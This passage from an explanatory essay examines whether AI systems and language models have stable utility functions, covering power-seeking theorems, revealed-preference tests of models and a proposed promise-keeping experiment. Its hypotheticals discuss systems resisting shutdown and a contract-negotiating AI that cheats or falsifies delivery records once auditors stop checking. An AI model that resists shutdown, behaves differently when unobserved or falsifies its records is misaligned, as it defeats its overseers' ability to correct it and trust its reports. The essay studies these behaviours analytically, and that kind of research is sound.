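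*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the results to systems that don't choose optimally, if changing their parameters can redirect them towards other outcomes. That makes the results more realistic, but we still need to know which parameters the developers will choose.

The forecast also changes if utility can depend on histories. Suppose that after the operator tries to switch it off, the system issues ten commands, each naming one of the three rooms. If it is on, it goes to each room it names and sees it. If it is off, its commands have no effect and it sees nothing. Ten commands can form 3^10 = 59,049 sequences. We again assume all rankings are equally likely.

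| What utility depends on | Possibilities if off | Possibilities if on | Chance that resisting is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the system ends up | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Everything it sees | 1 | 59,049 | 59,049/59,050 |
| Everything it sees and does | 59,049 | 59,049 | 1/2 |

The forecast is much stronger for utility over everything the system sees than for utility over where it ends up, because staying on leads to many more sequences of observations. It disappears when utility can also depend on the system's own actions, because the system then has as many possible histories when it is off as when it is on.

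This result assumes that a system can still issue commands when it is off. If we decide that it can't, only one history follows from being off, and resisting is again almost certain to be best. An arbitrary decision about what counts as an act therefore changes the forecast from even odds to near certainty, even though the system and its situation haven't changed.

Thorstad (2026) makes a similar objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the system can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states, one of them comes first in 3/4 of the rankings of all twelve end states, so we should now expect the system to go there willingly. One might reply that a sophisticated system would see little difference between Dreamland and being off. Thorstad sympathizes, but points out that we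 then can't infer much from the number of end states in the original problem either.

Thorstad also objects that a system acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Resisting shutdown also falls far short of taking power away from humanity, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

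Thorstad's objections do not refute the theorems, but they show that the forecast depends on an assumption about which reward functions training produces. We could test this assumption by training many systems in the same environment with rewards that developers might realistically use. If the count suggested that 75% of them would resist shutdown but only 5% did, we would conclude that the possible reward functions were not equally likely.

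### A negotiator that has kept every agreement

Suppose an AI system negotiates supply contracts for a firm and arranges the deliveries. Each contract earns the firm $3,000 if the system delivers what it promised, or $4,000 if it substitutes cheaper goods. Auditors have checked every delivery so far, with a $5,000 fine for any substitution, and the system has kept all 200 of its agreements. The auditors now stop checking, and the system knows it.

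If the system *maximizes the firm's profit with every act*, it will substitute cheaper goods in the next delivery. On this assumption, it kept its agreements only because breaking one would have saved $1,000 but cost $5,000 if a check caught it. It should therefore start breaking them as soon as the chance of a check falls below 1/5.

If the system's *policy maximizes profit*, its behavior depends on how many customers can tell whether it would cheat when nobody checks, perhaps by testing a copy of it. Suppose these customers refuse to sign if it would cheat. If half can tell, a policy of cheating on unchecked deliveries earns an average of $2,000 per customer, compared with $3,000 for always keeping agreements, so the system should keep them. If only a tenth can tell, cheating earns $3,600 and is the better policy. Keeping agreements is better whenever more than a quarter can tell.

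That forecast applies only if the system chose its policy, or developers selected it, taking unchecked deliveries into account. If auditors checked every delivery during training and no customer could test the system, a policy of always keeping agreements and a policy of cheating when unchecked earned the same, so training did not favour either. We then can't predict what the system will do at first when deliveries go unchecked, but we can predict how its policy should change once those deliveries count in its training.

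If the system *values keeping agreements*, we need to know how much, and we may not be able to infer this from the 200 agreements, because keeping them was also profitable. But suppose that in a few of them cheaper goods would have saved $8,000, which is $3,000 more than the fine, and the system still delivered the promised goods. If each dollar of profit adds the same utility, keeping an agreement must be worth at least $3,000 to the system. We should then expect it to keep agreements when cheating would gain only $1,000, whether or not customers can tell the difference. We can't yet predict what it will do when cheating would gain $10,000.

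On the *unrestricted reading*, either choice is possible.

| What the system maximizes | Half of customers can tell | A tenth of customers can tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Profit, with every act** | Breaks agreements | Breaks agreements |
| **Profit, with its policy** (after training that includes unchecked deliveries) | Keeps agreements | Breaks agreements |
| **Profit plus at least $3,000 for each agreement kept** | Keeps agreements | Keeps agreements |
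| **Some utility function or other** | Either | Either |

The forecast for a system that values keeping agreements also depends on exactly what it values. If it values only records showing that it kept them, it may deliver cheaper goods and falsify the records. If it gains $3,000 in utility from every agreement it keeps, it has a reason to sign thousands of trivial ones. If it loses $3,000 in utility from every agreement it breaks, it has no such reason, although both utility functions would have led to the same past deliveries.

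The system's utility might also be its total profit if it keeps every agreement and 0 if it ever breaks one. Suppose it expects to make $600,000 from contracts it is sure to fulfil, and a customer offers another contract worth $3,000 with a 1% risk of failed delivery. Accepting is worth 0.99 × $603,000 = $596,970, which is less than $600,000, so it should refuse. Either of the systems that put a fixed value of $3,000 on an agreement would accept.

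Testing any of these forecasts requires observing what the system delivers when it believes nobody is checking. Even a system that cares only about profit will keep the agreement if it thinks the chance of a secret check with the usual fine is more than one in five.

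## What have consistency tests of language models shown?

Researchers can already test a more modest claim on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They offer a model many menus and check whether one utility function fits all its choices. If utility depends only on what the model gets, Shah's construction can't guarantee a fit, because a function that fits the choice from one menu may not fit the choice from another. Economists devised the best-known test of this kind for consumers who buy goods at changing prices.

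### Two shopping trips that conflict

Suppose an agent has a budget of 5 to spend on two goods. When the goods cost 1 and 2, it buys one unit of the first and two of the second, written (1, 2). When they cost 2 and 1, it buys (2, 1).

| | Cost of (1, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Prices 1 and 2** | 5 (bought) | 4 |
| **Prices 2 and 1** | 4 | 5 (bought) |

On the first trip, the agent could have bought (2, 1) and had 1 left to spend on more of either good. If it likes having more, it must strictly prefer (1, 2) to (2, 1). The second trip implies the opposite by the same reasoning. No function can give each bundle a higher utility than the other.

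The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* rules out such conflicts. An agent reveals that it likes bundle *x* at least as much as *y* if it buys *x* when it could afford *y*, or if a chain of such purchases leads from *x* to *y*. If it has revealed this, the axiom requires that it never buy *y* when *x* costs less than *y*.

Some conflicts are worse than others, so economists often report the *critical cost efficiency index*, which Sydney Afriat introduced. We multiply every budget by a fraction *e* before working out which bundles the agent could have afforded, and the index is the largest *e* at which no conflict remains. In the example, the rejected bundle cost 4 out of a budget of 5 each time. If *e* is 0.9, the reduced budget is 4.5, so the agent could still have bought that bundle with money to spare, and the conflict remains. If *e* is 0.8, the reduced budget is exactly 4, which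 leaves no money to spare, so neither strict preference follows and the index is 0.8. A perfectly consistent agent scores 1.

*Afriat's theorem* says that a finite record of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function would have led to them. (Concave means roughly that extra units add less and less.) The theorem also gives a way to check. For each purchase *t*, we look for a utility *u*_*t* and a positive number *λ*_*t*, the value of an extra unit of money, such that for every other purchase *s*

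*u*_*s* − *u*_*t* ≤ *λ*_*t* × (cost of *s* at *t*'s prices − amount spent on *t*).

The two trips require *u*_2 − *u*_1 ≤ −*λ*_1 and *u*_1 − *u*_2 ≤ −*λ*_2. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −(*λ*_1 + *λ*_2), which is impossible. If the agent had bought (1, 3) on the second trip, that bundle would have cost 7 at the first prices, and *u*_1 = 0, *u*_2 = 1 and *λ*_1 = *λ*_2 = 1 would satisfy both of the resulting conditions.

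Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that, because the theorem works in both directions, an agent that passes can't fail any further test of whether a stable utility function fits the same choices. A defender could still reconcile the two conflicting trips by calling (2, 1) a different outcome when the first good is expensive, but the test doesn't let utility depend on prices.

### Stable utility without expected utility

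Passing this test doesn't show that an agent maximizes *expected* utility. Suppose an agent divides 100 points between two accounts, and a fair coin toss decides which of them pays out. Each point adds 1 unit of money to account A or 2 units to account B. An agent that puts everything into A, whatever the rates, satisfies the axiom because it maximizes the amount in A. But at these rates it gets a 50% chance of 100 units when it could have had a 50% chance of 200. An agent that prefers more money to less and maximizes expected utility wouldn't do that.

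If the agent doesn't know the odds, it might believe that A is more likely to pay. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a condition for a record of such choices to fit *some* belief together with *some* concave utility function for money. Suppose one asset pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and another pays 1 if it stays dry.

| | Price of rain asset | Price of dry asset | Budget | Purchase |
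|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First occasion** | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 rain, 1 dry |
| **Second occasion** | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 rain, 1.5 dry |

These purchases don't violate the revealed-preference axiom, because the agent couldn't have afforded the first bundle on the second occasion. But it bought more of the rain asset, and less of the dry one, when the rain asset was relatively more expensive. If its utility is concave, an extra unit of money on a rainy day is worth less to it when it already has 3 than when it has 2, and an extra unit on a dry day is worth more when it has 1 than when it has 1.5. So the agent should have been less willing to pay for the rain asset on the first occasion, whatever it believed about the weather. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no test of this kind on a language model.

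### Passing by accident

A test is informative only if an agent without stable preferences would probably fail it. In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed that economists measure a test's *power* to detect such agents by simulating agents who spend at random. Suppose an agent on the two shopping trips is equally likely to divide its budget in any way. Its purchases conflict only if it spends less than a third of its budget on the cheaper good both times, which happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. A random spender therefore passes eight times out of nine. With 25 budgets, there are 300 pairs of purchases that might conflict, so random spending is much easier to detect.

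Scoring higher than random spending doesn't show that an agent weighs one good against another. An agent that always spends half its budget on each good, whatever the prices, scores a perfect 1 for consistency because its purchases maximize the product of the two quantities. This rule is so simple that we would hardly call it weighing the goods against each other.

### Language models with a budget

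In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave budget tasks to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods. They ran the 25 rounds 100 times in each of four settings: two risky assets, money now or in a month, money for itself or someone else, and meat or tomatoes. Andrews reports that the average index exceeded 0.997 in every setting, higher than the average for people who did the same tasks.

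The score dropped significantly when Chen and colleagues wrote the prices as "Y points buy one unit" instead of "one point buys X units", without changing the budgets. It also dropped when they offered eleven fixed options. Andrews adds that a test with two goods and a limited number of budgets is fairly easy to pass. With only two goods, for example, a long chain of purchases can't produce a conflict unless some pair of purchases already conflicts.

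Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and sharing tasks on four later models. These are the average indices:

| | Risk | Sharing with another person |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| **People, range of averages across studies** | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

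A hundred simulated random spenders scored significantly lower than all four models, so the test had some power. But Wang and colleagues kept the earlier rounds in the conversation, so a model could follow the pattern of its previous answers. The two small models, Llama and Qwen, became less consistent when all 25 tasks came in one prompt, or when they had to pick from 21 listed options. Assigning a persona, such as an occupation, changed the models' preferences but didn't significantly change any model's consistency. So a forecaster who fits a utility function to a model under one prompt can't assume that the function still applies under another, even if the model scores 1 under both.

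People do much worse on harder tests. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, analysed an experiment in which 154 people divided money among three assets under 50 budgets. Only 20 people satisfied the axiom throughout, and the average index for all 154 was 0.870. Aguiar and Kashaev didn't test a language model's own preferences; they trained a model to forecast human purchases, using artificial records that satisfy the axiom. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues gave a language model a test with as many goods and budgets.

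*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) explains that the index also depends on which budgets the agent faces and can miss unstable preferences. Suppose an agent's mood changes at random, so that it sometimes spends everything on the first good and sometimes everything on the second. If it happens to want the cheaper good on both shopping trips, it buys (5, 0) and then (0, 5), and scores 1. If it happens to want the more expensive good both times, it buys (0, 2.5) and then (2.5, 0), and scores 0.5, even though its preferences are equally unstable in both cases.

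Andrews sees these tests as a way to evaluate and train AI systems without labelled answers, because researchers can generate thousands of choice problems and check a model's responses against each other. The same approach works for beliefs. If a model gives rain a probability of 60% and no rain a probability of 60%, it should be willing to pay $1.20 for two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't, and so lose 20 cents either way. A developer could penalize such failures during training. Andrews stresses that this would make the model more consistent but wouldn't improve its goals, since a model with a terrible utility function can pass every test.

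GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and the four models Wang and colleagues tested come from 2024 and early 2025. Researchers have since run consistency tests on newer models, but with other kinds of questions.

### Good portfolios and first options

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, separated consistency about what the options are worth from sensitivity to how they appear on the page. In June 2026 they tested twelve models that answer without reasoning first. Each prompt described two portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how much the return varies), and the model had to answer with a single letter. Here are the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for five of the twelve:

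| | Prefers higher return with lower risk | No cycle among three portfolios | Treats identical portfolios alike | Ignores a clearly worse third portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| **Claude 4.6 Sonnet** | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| **Claude 4.5 Haiku** | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| **Gemma 4 (31B)** | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| **Llama 3.1 (8B)** | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

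All twelve models preferred a portfolio that was better in both respects. Cycles were rare except in Claude 4.5 Haiku, where about one in seven of the testable triples formed one. (The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score for avoiding cycles, but its table lists a lower one for Haiku.) Random answers would form cycles in about half of the testable triples, because once A is chosen over B and B over C, a random third answer is equally likely to favor A or C.

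The other two columns measure the effect of presentation. When both options were the same portfolio, GPT-4o nearly always picked the same letter (a score of 0.009 means it did so more than 99% of the time). This is consistent with utility maximization, since an indifferent agent may break ties in any way. But a bias toward one position can also decide choices between different portfolios. Suppose a model values portfolio X at 1 more than portfolio Y and adds a bonus of 3 to whichever comes first. X then leads by 4 when it is first and Y leads by 2 when it is first, so the model always picks the first option.

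Buchanan and Foster remove the bonus by showing each pair in both orders and averaging, which correctly gives X a lead of 1. The high scores in the first two columns are based on these averages, so someone who asks the model only once, in one order, can't rely on those scores.

The last column measures how much the odds of choosing one portfolio over another change when a third, worse than both, is added. A score of 0.301 means that the odds change by a factor of about 5.6, so a model that favoured portfolio X over portfolio Y by 2 to 1 might then favour X by 11 to 1, or might favour Y instead. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences isn't, and that this instability affects its choices only when it is close to indifferent.

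They also fitted a utility function to each model. It equals the expected return minus *β* times the sum of the squares of the expected return and the standard deviation, both in percent, so a larger *β* means more aversion to risk. Every model was risk-averse, with *β* between about 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) and 0.011 for Ministral 3. These estimates can be used to make predictions that could be wrong. For example, suppose a model must choose between a return of 8% with a standard deviation of 20% and a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. It should take the riskier portfolio only if its *β* is below 4/905, or about 0.0044. We should therefore expect Qwen 3 (8B) to take it and GPT-4o, whose *β* is 0.007, to refuse. However, the fit varied a good deal and was much poorer for Claude 4.6 Sonnet than for GPT-4o.

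Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two values of *β* chosen beforehand, and report that its choices then closely matched those targets. Someone forecasting those choices therefore has a utility function fixed before the model makes them. Buchanan and Foster didn't test models that reason before answering.

### Do larger models have more coherent values?

The most ambitious claims come from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o, on 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". For each pair they tried, they asked the model which it would prefer, in both orders. They then fitted a utility with a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*² to each outcome, so that the predicted chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

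*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*_*x* − *μ*_*y*) / √(*σ*_*x*² + *σ*_*y*²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 1/2, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. A model whose preferences usually went in a circle, like the traveller's, couldn't fit.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Deciding each of the three preferences in a triple by coin toss would produce a cycle in 2 of 8 cases, or 25%. The fitted utilities also predicted preferences more accurately for more capable models.

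Mazeika and colleagues tested expected utility more directly by comparing a model's utility for a lottery with the probability-weighted average of its utilities for the prizes. The average gap between the two shrank as models became more capable, even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with the outcome of an election. Smaller gaps are still departures from expected utility, however, and Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in the models they tested, though fewer when the models reasoned at greater length.

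These are mostly stated preferences, so it matters whether the fitted utilities predict anything else. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time, so the utilities have some predictive value but miss a large share of the answers.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of stated preferences is easy, and that the real test is whether the function extends to new cases. It is fair to ask for that test, but they overstate how easy fitting is, since most random sets of preferences contain cycles and so can't be fitted by any utility function.

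To meet it, they turned 100 of the outcomes into "ladders" of seven versions, from least to most desirable. One ladder might run from a country that barely protects an endangered species to one that protects it very well. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, asking 20 times per pair. A model should choose a better version over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse version over that statement. If a model prefers version 5 to version 4, chooses version 4 over some statement, and chooses that statement over version 5, its preferences form a cycle.

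The tests covered 16 configurations, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two. When asked to compare two versions from the same ladder, the models picked the better one about 97% of the time. But on average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences never decreased. The table gives that percentage for six models, followed by the percentage of sequences with a statistically significant trend.

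| | Never falls: reasoning off | Never falls: reasoning on | Significant trend: off | Significant trend: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| **Nemotron-3-Super** | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| **GLM-4.5** | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

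Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more coherent, but that size doesn't clearly do so. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, which counts against a simple link with size. The conclusion about reasoning is less secure, partly because GLM-4.5 became less consistent with reasoning. A flat sequence also counts as never falling, so a model that always chooses the unrelated statement, however good the other option becomes, gets a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the table but also the fewest significant trends, and Ajayi and colleagues note that its curves were unusually flat. Reasoning reduced the share of significant trends in all six models, so some of the apparent gain in coherence may come from models responding less to improvements in the other option.

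A flat sequence isn't necessarily a fault, since a coherent agent may prefer some statements to anything on a ladder. But when a sequence is flat, this test can't distinguish firm preferences from a lack of interest in the variation. Sequences that fall are better evidence of a fault, because a coherent agent should hardly ever produce one, while seven win rates in random order would rise at every step only once in 5,040 times.

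Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures aren't just noise, because the models usually gave one answer nearly every time. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0. At that setting, a model always gives the answer with the highest internal score, however small its lead. At a temperature of 1, an answer with a lead of 0.01 would come up only about half the time. So the models may have been close to indifferent in many cases where they seemed decisive.

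Ajayi and colleagues' evidence about topics is harder to explain away. With reasoning switched on, an average of 89% of sequences never fell for questions about life and species, but only 39% for questions about personal freedom. They suggest that models reproduce real disagreements about values in their training texts.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 will often be far apart in utility, so a model can rank them without cycles even if its preferences are unsteady. Neighbouring versions on a ladder are close in utility, so unsteadiness would show there. The newest models in either study are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer ones have come out since.

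### Stated principles and particular cases

Models can also answer one kind of question consistently but depart from those answers when the question changes. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the general principles chosen by GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash with the models' choices in particular situations. The researchers asked, for example, whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then what a self-driving car should do if it could save five pedestrians by hitting one or two other people.

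One study scored models by the difference between how often they endorsed a principle across ten paraphrases and how often they followed it in particular cases. A model that endorsed a principle 90% of the time and followed it 50% of the time would score 0.4. The average score was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For questions about reciprocity, which are the closest to keeping agreements, the average was 0.617 for GPT-4.1 and 0.288 for Gemini.

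A difference between a model's stated principle and its choice is not always an inconsistency. Gu and colleagues ask whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner, and then have the model play Peter, who must choose between Veronica and Flora. A model could think that most people care more about looks and still give Peter different tastes. Similarly, someone might accept one death to save five people but not to save two. The result is still a reason not to forecast a model's conduct from its stated principles. Gu and colleagues tested no model as recent as GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6.

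### Promises to partners who may know the policy

None of these experiments shows whether a language model maximizes over acts or over policies. A model that always breaks its promises can be as consistent as one that always keeps them. Wang and colleagues had their models play the ultimatum game, but they varied the persona and the format of the questions, not how much a partner knew about the model's policy.

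An experiment could separate the two levels with a prisoner's dilemma in which the partner moves first. The model promises to cooperate. A share *v* of partners see how often it kept this promise in the last thousand sessions, and cooperate only if it usually did. The rest believe the promise and cooperate. If the partner cooperates, the model then chooses whether to keep its promise. By then it has been told *v* and that points count only for the present session.

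With the familiar payoffs, a policy of keeping the promise earns 2/3 from every partner. A policy of breaking it earns 1 from trusting partners and 1/3 from informed partners, who defect, for an average of 1 − 2*v*/3. So keeping the promise is the better policy when *v* is above 1/2. But once the partner has cooperated, breaking the promise always earns more in that session.

As in the intervention test, researchers should also raise the payoff for exploiting the partner, to identify a model that simply assigns value to keeping its word. If that payoff is 1.5 and *v* is 0.8, breaking promises yields 0.567 on average, and keeping them is still the better policy. But breaking a promise now gains 5/6 immediately, which is more than enough for a model that assigns 0.5 to keeping its word to break it.

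| What the model does | *v* = 0.2, exploitation pays 1 | *v* = 0.8, exploitation pays 1 | *v* = 0.8, exploitation pays 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximizes points with each act** | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |
| **Maximizes points with its policy** | Breaks | Keeps | Keeps |
| **Values its word at 0.5 points** | Keeps | Keeps | Breaks |
| **Keeps promises out of habit** | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

Showing informed partners a record of the model's past sessions avoids a problem that could arise if they questioned a copy of the model beforehand. If the model couldn't tell whether it was the copy or the real player, it would have a reason to keep its promise even when maximizing act by act, because its answer might still influence the partner.

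The consistency studies suggest that researchers should swap the order of the options, reword the instructions, and run each model with and without reasoning. They should also use unfamiliar stories, because a model may repeat a textbook answer to a familiar one such as the prisoner's dilemma. Using several stories helps rule out chance, since coin tosses would match the policy-level row in all three conditions of one story one time in eight, but would do so in each of ten stories only about once in a billion.

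A model might match that row because it works out the best policy when it reads the instructions, or because its training favoured such responses. To test the effect of training, researchers could train copies of an open model for points, some at *v* = 0.2 and others at *v* = 0.8, and then give them all the same promise to keep or break, without mentioning *v*. If training selects policies by their payoff, the copies trained at *v* = 0.8 should keep the promise more often.

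The same design works for threats. In the ultimatum game, a model could announce that it will reject any offer below half, and researchers could vary how many proposers see its record. With the offers used earlier, a model that maximizes by choosing a policy should reject low offers when more than 40% of proposers see its record.
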